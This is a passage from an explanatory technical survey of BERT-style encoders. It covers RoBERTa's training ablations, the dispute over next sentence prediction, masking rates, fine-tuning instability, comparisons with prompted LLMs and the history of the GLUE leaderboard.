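The larger difference is between the first two rows, where SQuAD 2.0 improves by two points although both versions use stored masks. Liu and colleagues trained on full-length inputs from the start, so their network processed about 131 billion tokens, three times as many as BERT. They also tuned the learning rate and an optimizer setting to which training was very sensitive. They list longer inputs among their main changes but did not test length alone. The scores are consistent with longer inputs helping, since SQuAD has long passages and improved, while MNLI has short sentence pairs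 and did not.

### The dispute over next sentence prediction

Devlin and colleagues had reported that NSP, the task of deciding whether one segment followed another, was worth keeping. When they trained BERT-base without it, accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.4 to 84.9. Scores fell by 0.5 points on MNLI, 0.6 on SQuAD 1.1, and 0.2 or less on MRPC and SST-2.

Liu and colleagues got a different result. They compared four ways of filling the input, two with NSP and two without.

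| Input | NSP | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments, as in BERT | yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | yes | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text, may run into the next document | no | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | no | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

Without NSP, scores rose on every task except SST-2, which fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Inputs of two single sentences did worst, probably because they are too short for the network to learn how distant words relate. Continuous text from a single document did best, but its input lengths and batch sizes vary. To keep comparisons simple, Liu and colleagues used continuous text that could cross document boundaries for the rest of their work.

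They explain the disagreement by saying that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the NSP loss but kept the input format. Half of the inputs in that format consist of two unrelated pieces of text, so a hidden word in one piece gets no useful context from the other. A network trained this way would have the drawback of NSP without any of its benefit.

Liu and colleagues suggested this only as a possibility and did not train such a network. They also left QNLI, the task whose score fell most in BERT's experiment, out of their comparison.

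In *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020) trained networks of BERT-base's size with and without next-sentence prediction (NSP), on 10 billion tokens in inputs of 128 tokens. The average score over eight GLUE tasks was 78.8 with masked training alone and 77.5 with NSP added. NSP lowered the score on all eight tasks, including QNLI (from 86.7 to 86.0). Over five pretraining runs with different random seeds, the average had a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

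They also trained a network with split inputs and no NSP loss, the setup that Liu and colleagues suspected BERT's ablation had used. They concluded that NSP does harm because it splits the context and teaches the network little about meaning. The splitting probably does more harm in their short inputs than it would in inputs of 512 tokens, but BERT also used short inputs for most of its training.

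Other tasks on pairs of texts did help in the same experiments. Training the network to tell whether two neighbouring segments were in the right order gave an average of 79.1. The best single addition was training it to match each text with its true continuation among all the continuations in the batch, which scored 80.3. Each text went through the network separately, so no input mixed two documents. A combination of several such tasks reached 81.7, with RTE rising from 60.6 to 70.4.

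This evidence favours dropping NSP, and Yang and colleagues also left it out of the large XLNet because it gave no consistent gain. The idea behind NSP, that training a network to relate two texts is useful, held up better than the task itself.

### Larger batches and a byte-level vocabulary

To test batch size, Liu and colleagues kept the total number of sequences fixed and varied the number in each step. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, and larger batches needed a higher one.

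| Batch size | Steps | Perplexity on held-out text | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,000,000 | 3.99 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| 2,048 | 125,000 | 3.68 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| 8,192 | 31,000 | 3.77 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

Of the three batch sizes compared, the two larger ones made the network better at filling in hidden words, but only the middle one helped on MNLI, by half a point. RoBERTa's batch size of 8,192 did no better on the tasks than BERT's 256. Its advantage is that a large batch can be divided among many processors. The large RoBERTa model trained for 100,000 steps in about a day on 1,024 graphics processors.

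RoBERTa's byte-level vocabulary did not raise scores either. BERT builds its tokens from characters, and web text contains far more kinds of characters than a vocabulary of 30,000 can hold. A byte-level vocabulary builds its tokens from the 256 possible bytes, so it can represent any text without an "unknown" token. Liu and colleagues adopted it for this reason, although it did slightly worse on some tasks in early trials and its larger size added about 15 million weights to the smaller model.

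When trained on as many sequences as BERT, the best of these networks scored 85.2 on MNLI, compared with 84.3 for the original BERT-base. The same network, with the new vocabulary, reached 87.6 after training on all the text for 500,000 large batches.

### More text and more steps

Liu and colleagues then trained networks with the same layers and vector sizes as BERT-large. They first used only books and Wikipedia, then added news articles, web pages linked from Reddit, and story-like web text, and finally trained for longer.

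| Model | Text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | books and Wikipedia | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 81.8 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | books and Wikipedia | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa, 300,000 steps | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 90.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 | 89.4 | 86.6 |

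RoBERTa's largest gain over BERT on MNLI, 2.4 points, came before Liu and colleagues added any training text. They credit it to their design choices, because both models trained on nearly the same corpus. But RoBERTa processed over three times as many sequences, and most of BERT's were only 128 tokens long, so RoBERTa processed about ten times as many tokens, roughly 420 billion against 43 billion. In the experiments on the smaller network, which held the number of sequences fixed, no single change gained more than 0.7 points on MNLI. Longer training therefore probably accounts for most of the 2.4 points.

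Ten times as much text added only 0.3 points on MNLI, and the RTE score fell. The gain is surprisingly small, because the model must have seen the smaller corpus many times. Yang and colleagues counted 3.9 billion tokens in their copy of the two sources, so 420 billion tokens would be roughly a hundred passes. Extra text might matter more in longer runs, but Liu and colleagues did not train for 500,000 steps on the small corpus. They also note that their larger corpus is more varied, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and variety.

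### The exchange with XLNet

XLNet's first published version scored 89.8 on MNLI and BERT-large scored 86.6, but XLNet had trained on 126 GB of text and on four times as many sequences as BERT. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer called the comparison a little unfair and asked for one on the same corpus with a version of BERT that masks whole words. When both models trained only on books and Wikipedia, XLNet scored 88.4 and the best of three BERT variants scored 87.3.

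RoBERTa then passed XLNet, scoring 89.0 to 88.4 when both were trained on books and Wikipedia and 90.2 to 89.8 when both used their full corpora. RoBERTa had more training in both comparisons. On books and Wikipedia, it processed 100,000 batches of 8,192 sequences, while XLNet processed a million batches of 256, less than a third as many sequences. On the full corpora, RoBERTa processed four times as many sequences as XLNet. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might also improve with more tuning.

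Yang and colleagues tested this by retraining XLNet on their own 126 GB of text with RoBERTa's batch size and number of steps. XLNet scored 90.8 on MNLI and regained its lead over RoBERTa, by 0.6 points. The table below orders the MNLI scores by training budget.

| Sequences processed | Masked training | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 billion, books and Wikipedia | 86.6 (BERT-large); 87.3 (best of three variants) | 88.4 |
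| 0.8 billion (RoBERTa), 1.0 billion (XLNet) | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| 4.1 billion | 90.2 | 90.8 |

XLNet leads at every budget, by 1.1 points over the best BERT variant at the smallest and by 0.5 or 0.6 points in the two larger runs. Going from the smallest budget to the largest adds 2.4 points for XLNet and about three for masked training, although part of that gain comes from the additional text. The gain from the larger budget is therefore about twice XLNet's lead at the smallest budget and at least four times its lead in the larger runs. Even the half-point lead can't be attributed to the training task alone, because XLNet also has relative positions and a memory of earlier text, and the two groups used different corpora.

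The comparison shows that masked training with a budget similar to XLNet's could close most of XLNet's original 3.2-point lead over BERT, which few readers could have known from the leaderboard. XLNet's idea may still have value, because the extra points from the larger budget required sixteen times as many sequences, whereas a better method improves results at any budget.

It also shows how hard it is to tell when a model has trained enough. In their first version, Yang and colleagues wrote that XLNet still underfitted its text after 500,000 steps, but that further training did not improve results on the tasks. The retrained model, with four times as many sequences, gained a full point. This may be because the learning rate falls towards zero by the end of a run, so adding steps to a finished run is different from planning a longer one.

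### Where extra training stops helping

Liu and colleagues thought that even their longest run, about 2.1 trillion tokens, would probably have benefited from more training. Their MNLI scores suggest that little was left to gain, since going from 100,000 to 300,000 batches added 0.7 points and going from 300,000 to 500,000 added 0.2. SQuAD 2.0 scores showed less sign of levelling off, with gains of 1.0 and 0.7.

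Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, took the experiment about four times further. They trained two encoders, with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, on 8.8 trillion tokens each, with 30% of the tokens masked. At intervals they copied each network, lowered the copy's learning rate to zero as at the end of a normal run, and tested the copy, to avoid judging a network whose learning rate was still high.

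Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 levelled off at 1 to 2 trillion tokens for both encoder sizes. Scores on BEIR, a set of 15 tests of finding documents relevant to a query, did not improve significantly after the first measurement, at 275 billion tokens. The loss kept falling on both training and held-out text, so the encoders were still getting better at filling in hidden words, but this no longer improved their scores on the tasks.

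The ceiling may be specific to encoders. Park and colleagues compared their larger encoder with SmolLM2, a decoder with 1.7 billion weights, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. With five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, both models improved throughout pretraining. With fine-tuning on similar questions, the encoder's scores levelled off as pretraining continued, while the decoder's kept rising.

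Repeated text is another possible cause. The mixture that Park and colleagues describe contains about 1.2 trillion unique tokens. If the long run used the same mixture, it went through the text about seven times, and the scores stopped rising around when most of it began to repeat. The falling loss on held-out text shows that the networks were still learning something from the repeats, but a run on 8.8 trillion tokens of new text would be a better test of whether repetition is the cause. The choice of sources seems to matter less. In preliminary trials, changing the proportions of web pages, code and other text during training barely affected the scores after fine-tuning.

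### How much of the text to hide

RoBERTa kept BERT's rule of hiding 15% of the tokens. Several later studies found that hiding more works better, especially in larger models, but they used short training runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens. Hiding fewer tokens gives a model fewer predictions to learn from in each text, so it learns more slowly and is at a disadvantage in a short run.

Park and colleagues therefore trained at each masking rate on enough text for scores to level off, from 1 trillion tokens at the highest rates to 5 trillion at the lowest. The results below are for their encoder with 150 million weights. The GLUE figure is a dev-set average without WNLI, and the BEIR score gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the search results.

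| Tokens hidden | Tokens processed | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 trillion | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 15% | 2 trillion | 88.9 | 43.8 |
| 30% | 1 trillion | 88.3 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 1 trillion | 87.5 | 45.0 |

Hiding fewer tokens during training improves classification but worsens retrieval. The encoder trained with 6% of tokens hidden processed five times as much text as the 50% encoder but made fewer predictions, about 300 billion against 500 billion, so the number of predictions cannot explain its higher GLUE score. Larger networks followed the same pattern. Raising the share from 15% to 50% lowered the GLUE score of the encoder with 1.3 billion weights by 1.1 points (91.8 to 90.7) and raised its BEIR score by 0.9.

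For the smallest encoder of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 64.4 to 58.5 when the share of hidden tokens rose from 20% to 50%. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in small models, hiding 40% of tokens gave no significant gain over 15%, while hiding only one token per sequence lowered the GLUE score by about a point. At that scale, a very low rate probably gives the model too few predictions to learn from.

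Park and colleagues attribute the classification result to the context that masking removes. Fine-tuning uses complete text, and a network trained on heavily masked text has had less practice with it. To test this explanation, they also trained encoders with ELECTRA's method, which replaces words with plausible alternatives instead of mask tokens and so removes less information. Its advantage over masking was largest at a rate of about 15%, and the two were almost equal at 3%, where both methods remove little context.

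This check leaves out CoLA, the test of whether a sentence is acceptable English. Detecting replaced words is so similar to CoLA that 100 billion tokens of such training raised one encoder's CoLA score from 61.6 to 71.5, while the average of its other GLUE scores rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. With eight tasks counted equally, CoLA alone would have added 1.2 points to the average. A 1.2-point difference between two models' GLUE averages can therefore come from a single task that resembles the pretraining.

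The retrieval result is harder to explain. A search system uses an encoder to turn each document and each query into one vector, then compares the vectors. Encoders trained with more masking spread these vectors over more dimensions, which should make documents easier to tell apart. But when Park and colleagues added a loss term that forces the vectors apart, an encoder trained with 6% masking improved less on BEIR than it would have with 50% masking, and its GLUE score fell.

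They got closer to both goals by training at both rates at once. Each batch contained four sequences with 5% of tokens hidden for every one with 50% hidden. Both kinds of sequence used the same network except for the last layer, which turns vectors into predicted words. This encoder scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, almost exactly the best score that any single rate reached on each benchmark. With a shared last layer, it scored 88.9 and 44.7. An encoder trained by gradually lowering the rate from 50% to 6% scored 88.8 and 43.9.

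The finished UltraBERT models also learned to match the predictions of the encoder with 1.3 billion weights, but only on sequences with few hidden tokens. In trials with an encoder of 380 million weights, this matching had raised the GLUE score from 90.2 to 90.8 at 15% masking, but had lowered the BEIR score from 47.2 to 46.5 at 50% masking. The finished model of that size scored 91.0 on GLUE and 47.7 on BEIR. Park and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings on the same dev sets that they report, so the GLUE figures are probably slightly high, but this applies equally to every masking rate they compared.

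## Fine-tuning: from a pretrained network to a task

Every score in the comparisons of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa also depends on fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training that follows pretraining. After pretraining, BERT-base is good at filling in hidden words but has no way to output labels such as "entailment" or "contradiction".

### One run on MNLI

In the contradictory pair from the ESIM example, the premise is "A kid is playing in the garden" and the hypothesis is "A kid is taking a nap in the garden". The training program packs both into one sequence of 19 tokens, with the premise as segment A and the hypothesis as segment B. BERT already processed 256 million sequences in this format during pretraining.

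The classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token, which Devlin and colleagues call C. For MNLI they add a matrix W like GPT's, with a row of 768 weights for each of the three labels. Its 2,304 weights are about 0.002% of the network. Multiplying C by each row gives three scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label) = softmax(CWᵀ)

L = −log P(correct label)

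If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the loss for this pair is 0.41. If the correct label had been entailment, the loss would have been 2.41. W starts from small random values, so the first probabilities are usually close to a third each, which gives a loss of about 1.10.

After each batch of 32 pairs, the optimizer changes W and all the pretrained weights slightly to reduce the loss. Three passes (epochs) over MNLI's 392,702 pairs take about 36,800 steps. Devlin and colleagues used each task's dev set to choose among four learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005, a fifth to a half of the pretraining rate. They did not use ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing or its separate learning rate for each layer. They reported that fine-tuning took at most an hour on one Google TPU device, while pretraining BERT-base took four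 days on four of them.

### Answer spans, names and multiple choice

SQuAD needs a stretch of text instead of a label, so the output layer changes. The question becomes segment A and the passage segment B, and the only new weights are two vectors, S and E, with 768 numbers each. If Tᵢ is the final vector of token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

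The probability that the answer ends at a token has the same form, with E in place of S. The network outputs the span from i to j with the highest S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, where j cannot come before i. BiDAF's rule, which picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities, would give the same result because the denominators are the same for every span. For SQuAD 2.0, the network treats an unanswerable question as one whose answer starts and ends at the classification token. It gives a real answer only if its best span scores higher than this "no answer" span by a margin, which Devlin and colleagues set on the dev set.

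To find names of people, places and organisations, a classifier labels each word using its final vector. When a word consists of several fragments, the classifier uses only the first fragment's vector, so the label for "flightless" comes from the vector for "flight".

SWAG has 113,000 items, each a sentence with four possible continuations, and the task is to choose the most plausible one. As in GPT, each input sequence pairs the sentence with one continuation, and one new vector turns each sequence's C into a score. BERT-large chose correctly on 86.3% of test items, compared with 59.2% for ESIM with ELMo.

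### Frozen features or fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT-base as a source of fixed word vectors, as in ELMo. They froze its weights and trained only a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a classifier on top of it to recognize named entities.

| Method | Dev F1 on finding names |
|---|---|
| Frozen, input vectors only | 91.0 |
| Frozen, top layer | 94.9 |
| Frozen, second layer from the top | 95.6 |
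| Frozen, top four layers joined end to end | 96.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.4 |

Fine-tuning beats the best frozen version by only 0.3 points, but the frozen version needs an LSTM with millions of randomly initialised weights, and someone has to design it and choose which layers to feed it. In Peters, Ruder and Smith's comparison, frozen features fell much further behind on MRPC, where the network on top had only 3,668 sentence pairs to train on.

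The top layer alone does worse than the one below it, probably because the top layer is the most specialised for predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning experiments also support this explanation.

### When the random seed decides

The initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples are random in each fine-tuning run, and they greatly affect BERT-large's results on small datasets. Devlin and colleagues found some runs unstable, so they ran several and kept the one with the best score on the development set.

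Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured the effect of random seeds by fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times. Within each task, they varied only the seeds for initialisation and data order. They tried every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and 15 of each on SST-2.

| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
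|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,668 | 2,490 | 8,551 | 67,349 |
| Standard deviation of dev score | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Highest earlier published dev score | 90.7 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| Best run | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |

On the three small tasks, some runs did no better than always giving the more common answer, which accounts for part of the spread. The initialisation and the data order contributed about equally to the spread. One of the 25 initialisations was the best on both CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2.

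The gains in the last row are partly luck. RTE's dev set has 277 pairs, and the score of 77.3 is from the best of 625 runs, chosen by their scores on those same pairs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, kept separate test data and found that choosing among too many runs eventually lowers the expected test score. They recommend five or ten runs.

The spread also makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. XLNet's lead over BERT on RTE in the same-text comparison was 7.2 points, about one standard deviation in these runs. Developers who discard failed runs would see less variation, though.

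Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early to save computation, since failures usually show within the first epoch. With enough computation for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan in their simulations was to start 41 runs, train each for 30% of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising.

### What makes runs fail

Researchers had mostly blamed failed fine-tuning runs on catastrophic forgetting and small datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*.

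To test whether forgetting explains failed fine-tuning, researchers took three failed and three successful runs on RTE and measured how well each network could still fill in hidden words. The failed networks had become worse at it. Restoring the pretrained weights in about 10 of the 24 layers, starting from the top, was often enough to recover the ability. The successful networks showed the same pattern more mildly. The failed networks had not learned RTE either, since their training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for giving both answers equal probability. Forgetting comes from learning a new task, so it does not explain these failures.

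Cutting CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each made many more fine-tuning runs fail when training lasted three epochs. Almost none failed when training ran for as many steps as on the full dataset, so the number of steps affected failures more than the number of examples did. Accuracy was still lower with fewer examples.

The cause they identified is an optimisation problem. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers shrink almost to nothing, so those layers hardly train. Much of this goes back to a detail of Adam, the optimizer. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, which distorts the early steps, and the standard algorithm compensates by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

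√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

BERT's original code leaves out Adam's bias-correction factor. This makes the first step 3.2 times as large as it should be, the twelfth about 6.6 times and the thousandth 1.3 times. A three-epoch run on RTE with batches of 32 has only about 230 steps, and the last is still 2.2 times as large as it should be. On MNLI the error shrinks to about 1% after the first tenth of training, which helps to explain why large datasets gave stable results. The usual practice of raising the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of a run only partly offsets the error.

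Zhang, Wu and colleagues independently reached the same diagnosis. Without the correction, 48% of their RTE runs scored below 55%, close to chance. They list Dodge and colleagues' study among those that used the uncorrected optimizer, so some of the spread in the 2,100 runs probably comes from this omission.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. They ran 25 seeds for each setting.

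| BERT-large, dev scores | RTE mean | RTE standard deviation | CoLA mean | CoLA standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 50.9 | 4.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 |
| Correction and 20 epochs | 67.3 | 2.7 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

With the original recipe, the average RTE run scored below the 53% achieved by always giving the more common answer. Runs with almost the same training loss still differed in dev accuracy, so the remaining variation has a different source. BERT-base had no such instability in these experiments or in earlier work.

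Zhang, Wu and colleagues also reset between one and six of BERT-large's top layers to random values before fine-tuning. Although this discards part of the pretraining, it raised the average score on every dataset in three-epoch runs, including RTE, which rose from 69.5 to 72.6. This is consistent with the frozen top layer's weak results on named-entity recognition. Once they had corrected Adam, several fixes proposed by other researchers helped less than originally reported, including ULMFiT's lower learning rates for lower layers.

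### Why a few thousand examples can be enough

Fine-tuning works even on small datasets, which is surprising because a network with hundreds of millions of weights could easily memorise 3,668 examples. How much it learns from few examples depends on the task. Zhang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on 1,000 examples of several GLUE tasks. With longer training and reset top layers, it scored 91.2% on SST-2, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and 68.8% on MNLI, a natural language inference task. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on the full training sets, and it scored 93.7% on SST-2 and 86.6% on MNLI, which are 2.5 and 17.8 points higher.

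Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning really needs to adjust. They kept all D pretrained weights fixed at their starting values θ₀ and trained only a short list of d numbers, θᵈ:

θ = θ₀ + P(θᵈ)

P is a fixed random projection that turns the d numbers into a change for every weight. With two trainable numbers a and b, for example, one weight might change by 0.5a − b, another by a + 2b and a third by 0.3b − a. Training can change the weights only in the combinations that P allows. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest d that gives 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%.

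| Model | MRPC (3,668 examples) | QQP (363,846 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, but tuning 207 numbers was enough for MRPC. Larger models needed fewer numbers, as did models with better pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured this count, called the intrinsic dimension, for six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although the network had never trained on any of the tasks. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes the average language task simpler to describe, so a few examples can determine the right solution.

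A theoretical result supports this. For a network with d trainable parameters and m training examples, the test error exceeds the training error by at most a term of order √(d/m). For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, √(207/3,668) is 0.24. Setting d to all 355 million weights gives 311, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The result omits a constant factor, so 0.24 is not a prediction of the gap.

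The argument has two weak points. First, as Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge, the result covers only networks trained through the projection, and nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few dimensions. Second, 90% is a low target on MRPC. On the average of accuracy and F1 that Dodge and colleagues used, always answering "same meaning" scores about 75 and RoBERTa-large scores 90.9, so the target would be about 82. The 207 numbers account for the first several points above that baseline. Competing models differ in the last few points, and the experiment does not measure how many numbers those require.

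### MNLI first, then RTE

RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, but MNLI has about 158 times as many training pairs. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, exploited this by fine-tuning pretrained models first on a large labelled dataset and then on the small target task. They tried MNLI, SNLI, the Quora question pairs and fake-sentence detection as the intermediate task. In the scores Dodge and colleagues collected, this raised BERT-large's RTE dev accuracy from 70.0 to 83.4, close to XLNet's 83.8. CoLA stayed at 62.1, and MRPC rose only from 90.7 to 90.9.

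With the optimizer corrected, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that training on MNLI first still raised the RTE score on held-out pairs from 69.5 to 81.8, while longer training alone raised it to 72.3. Devlin and colleagues had also seen substantial improvements on RTE from training on both tasks together, but they reported only single-task results. Published RTE scores can therefore differ by more than ten points depending on whether the model was also trained on MNLI.

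Extra labelled data helps much less when the target task is already large. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before fine-tuning it on SQuAD, and this raised its SQuAD F1 by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs

A large language model (LLM) can classify text without any fine-tuning. The user describes the task and the possible labels in a prompt (*zero-shot*), perhaps with a few solved examples (*few-shot*), and the model generates the label. Whether this beats a fine-tuned encoder depends largely on how much labelled data each model is given.

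Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, compared BERT-like encoders with LLMs on six datasets. They fine-tuned four encoders of 100 to 125 million weights on 70% of each dataset. They gave zero-shot prompts to Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and also trained a small classifier on the LLM's internal vectors, a form of feature extraction.

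| Task | Best fine-tuned encoder | Classifier on LLM vectors | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.6 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| The same, disguised with emoji | 85.4 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
| The same, disguised with homophones | 84.5 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 75.7 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

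The figures are accuracies. The last column is an uneven comparison because the encoders learned from thousands of labels, while the prompted LLM was given none. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and the encoders still lead on four tasks and tie on one. They do clearly worse on false statements, where the answer depends on facts about the world that a limited training set cannot cover.

GPT-4o, a larger LLM, also did worse than the best encoder on hate speech. Its F1 on the undisguised posts was 79.6, against 89.4 for the encoder, but it too had no training on the task.

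In *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, Meinert and Koufakou (2026) found that a zero-shot Llama model consistently did worse than a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Few-shot prompting, with solved examples in the prompt, made Llama competitive on several datasets, but not all.

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared encoders with LLMs on speed and price as well as accuracy. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the LLMs were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each dataset, the table gives the most accurate encoder and the most accurate prompted LLM, with their median response times and the cost of a million requests at January 2026 prices.

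| Dataset | Training examples for the encoder | Encoder: F1, time, cost | LLM: F1, time, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 25,000 | 94.8, 622 ms, $33 | 96.5, 1,315 ms, $2,120 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | 94.4, 147 ms, $8 | 94.4, 1,109 ms, $600 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 94.6, 189 ms, $10 | 91.4, 1,435 ms, $441 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 99.4, 203 ms, $11 | 98.8, 1,128 ms, $752 |

The LLM in every row is Claude Sonnet 4.5. It won on IMDb without any training, as did GPT-4o, which scored 96.1 with a zero-shot prompt. GPT-4o was also faster there than RoBERTa, at 345 milliseconds, because the reviews are long and the encoders ran on two CPU cores.

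The fine-tuned encoders are 44 to 77 times cheaper than the LLMs in these rows. Part of the LLMs' cost is avoidable, since few-shot examples on IMDb raised Claude's score by only 0.03 points and its cost from $1,175 to $2,120. The encoder figures assume a server that is never idle and leave out the cost of fine-tuning and labelling the training examples. For a task with few requests and no existing labels, prompting an LLM could easily be cheaper. Stronger LLMs have appeared since, so the accuracy gaps on AG News and DBpedia may have narrowed.

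The result reverses when the LLM is fine-tuned as well. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025, *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*) fine-tuned both kinds of model on 22 topic and sentiment datasets. The smaller models were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, and the five LLMs had 7 to 8 billion weights. To fit the LLMs on one graphics card, they used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen in compressed form and trains a small set of added ones. An LLM had the highest F1 on 21 of the 22 datasets. The LLMs' average advantage over the smaller models was 1.9%, and they took 8.5 times as long to train and run.

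Results on AG News show how much labeled training data matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4 when prompted in Valdes Gonzalez's test. In the benchmark of Cunha and colleagues, which split the data differently, logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 91.5 after less than seven minutes of computation. RoBERTa scored 94.2 after about two hours and twenty minutes, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 95.7 after about 14 hours.

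Model size and the amount of pretraining text probably account for much of the LLMs' lead. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that a fully fine-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, about 200 times as many as RoBERTa-large, beat that model. It also reports that the decoders were pretrained on trillions of tokens and the encoders on billions. A similar advantage put a decoder ahead on MNLI in Okada and colleagues' comparison.

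## The sequence of leaderboard leaders and how their scores were made

An entry on the GLUE leaderboard contains predictions for nine tasks. For each task, the entry's developers can use a different network, add labelled data or reformulate it. A GLUE score therefore measures the whole procedure, not just the pretrained model.

### Official GLUE scores

Each date below is the date of a published copy of the leaderboard, except for GPT, BERT, ALBERT, T5 and ELECTRA, which are dated by the month of their release.

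| Date | System | Developer | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT-large | Google | 80.5 |
| 25 February 2019 | MT-DNN | Microsoft | 82.7 |
| 1 April 2019 | MT-DNN, distilled | Microsoft | 83.7 |
| May 2019 | Human estimate | | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon and Google | 88.4 |
| 25 July 2019 | MT-DNN, ensembles | Microsoft | 87.6 |
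| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 88.5 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT | Google | 89.4 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 90.3 |
| March 2020 | ELECTRA | Stanford and Google | 89.4 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | Microsoft | 90.8 |

XLNet was the first of these to pass the human estimate, about six weeks after its publication.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has far fewer weights than BERT. This let its developers widen the vectors from 1,024 numbers to as many as 4,096, which greatly increased the computation needed to run the model. They also replaced next sentence prediction with the task of telling whether two neighbouring segments are in the right order.

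ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced words. A small second network might change "A kid is playing in the garden" to "A kid is sleeping in the garden", and the main network should then mark "sleeping" as replaced. Only the main network is fine-tuned.

T5 keeps both the encoder and the decoder of the original Transformer and treats every task as producing text. For MNLI, it outputs the label as a word, such as "entailment", so it needs no new output layer. Its largest version has 11 billion weights, about 32 times as many as BERT-large.

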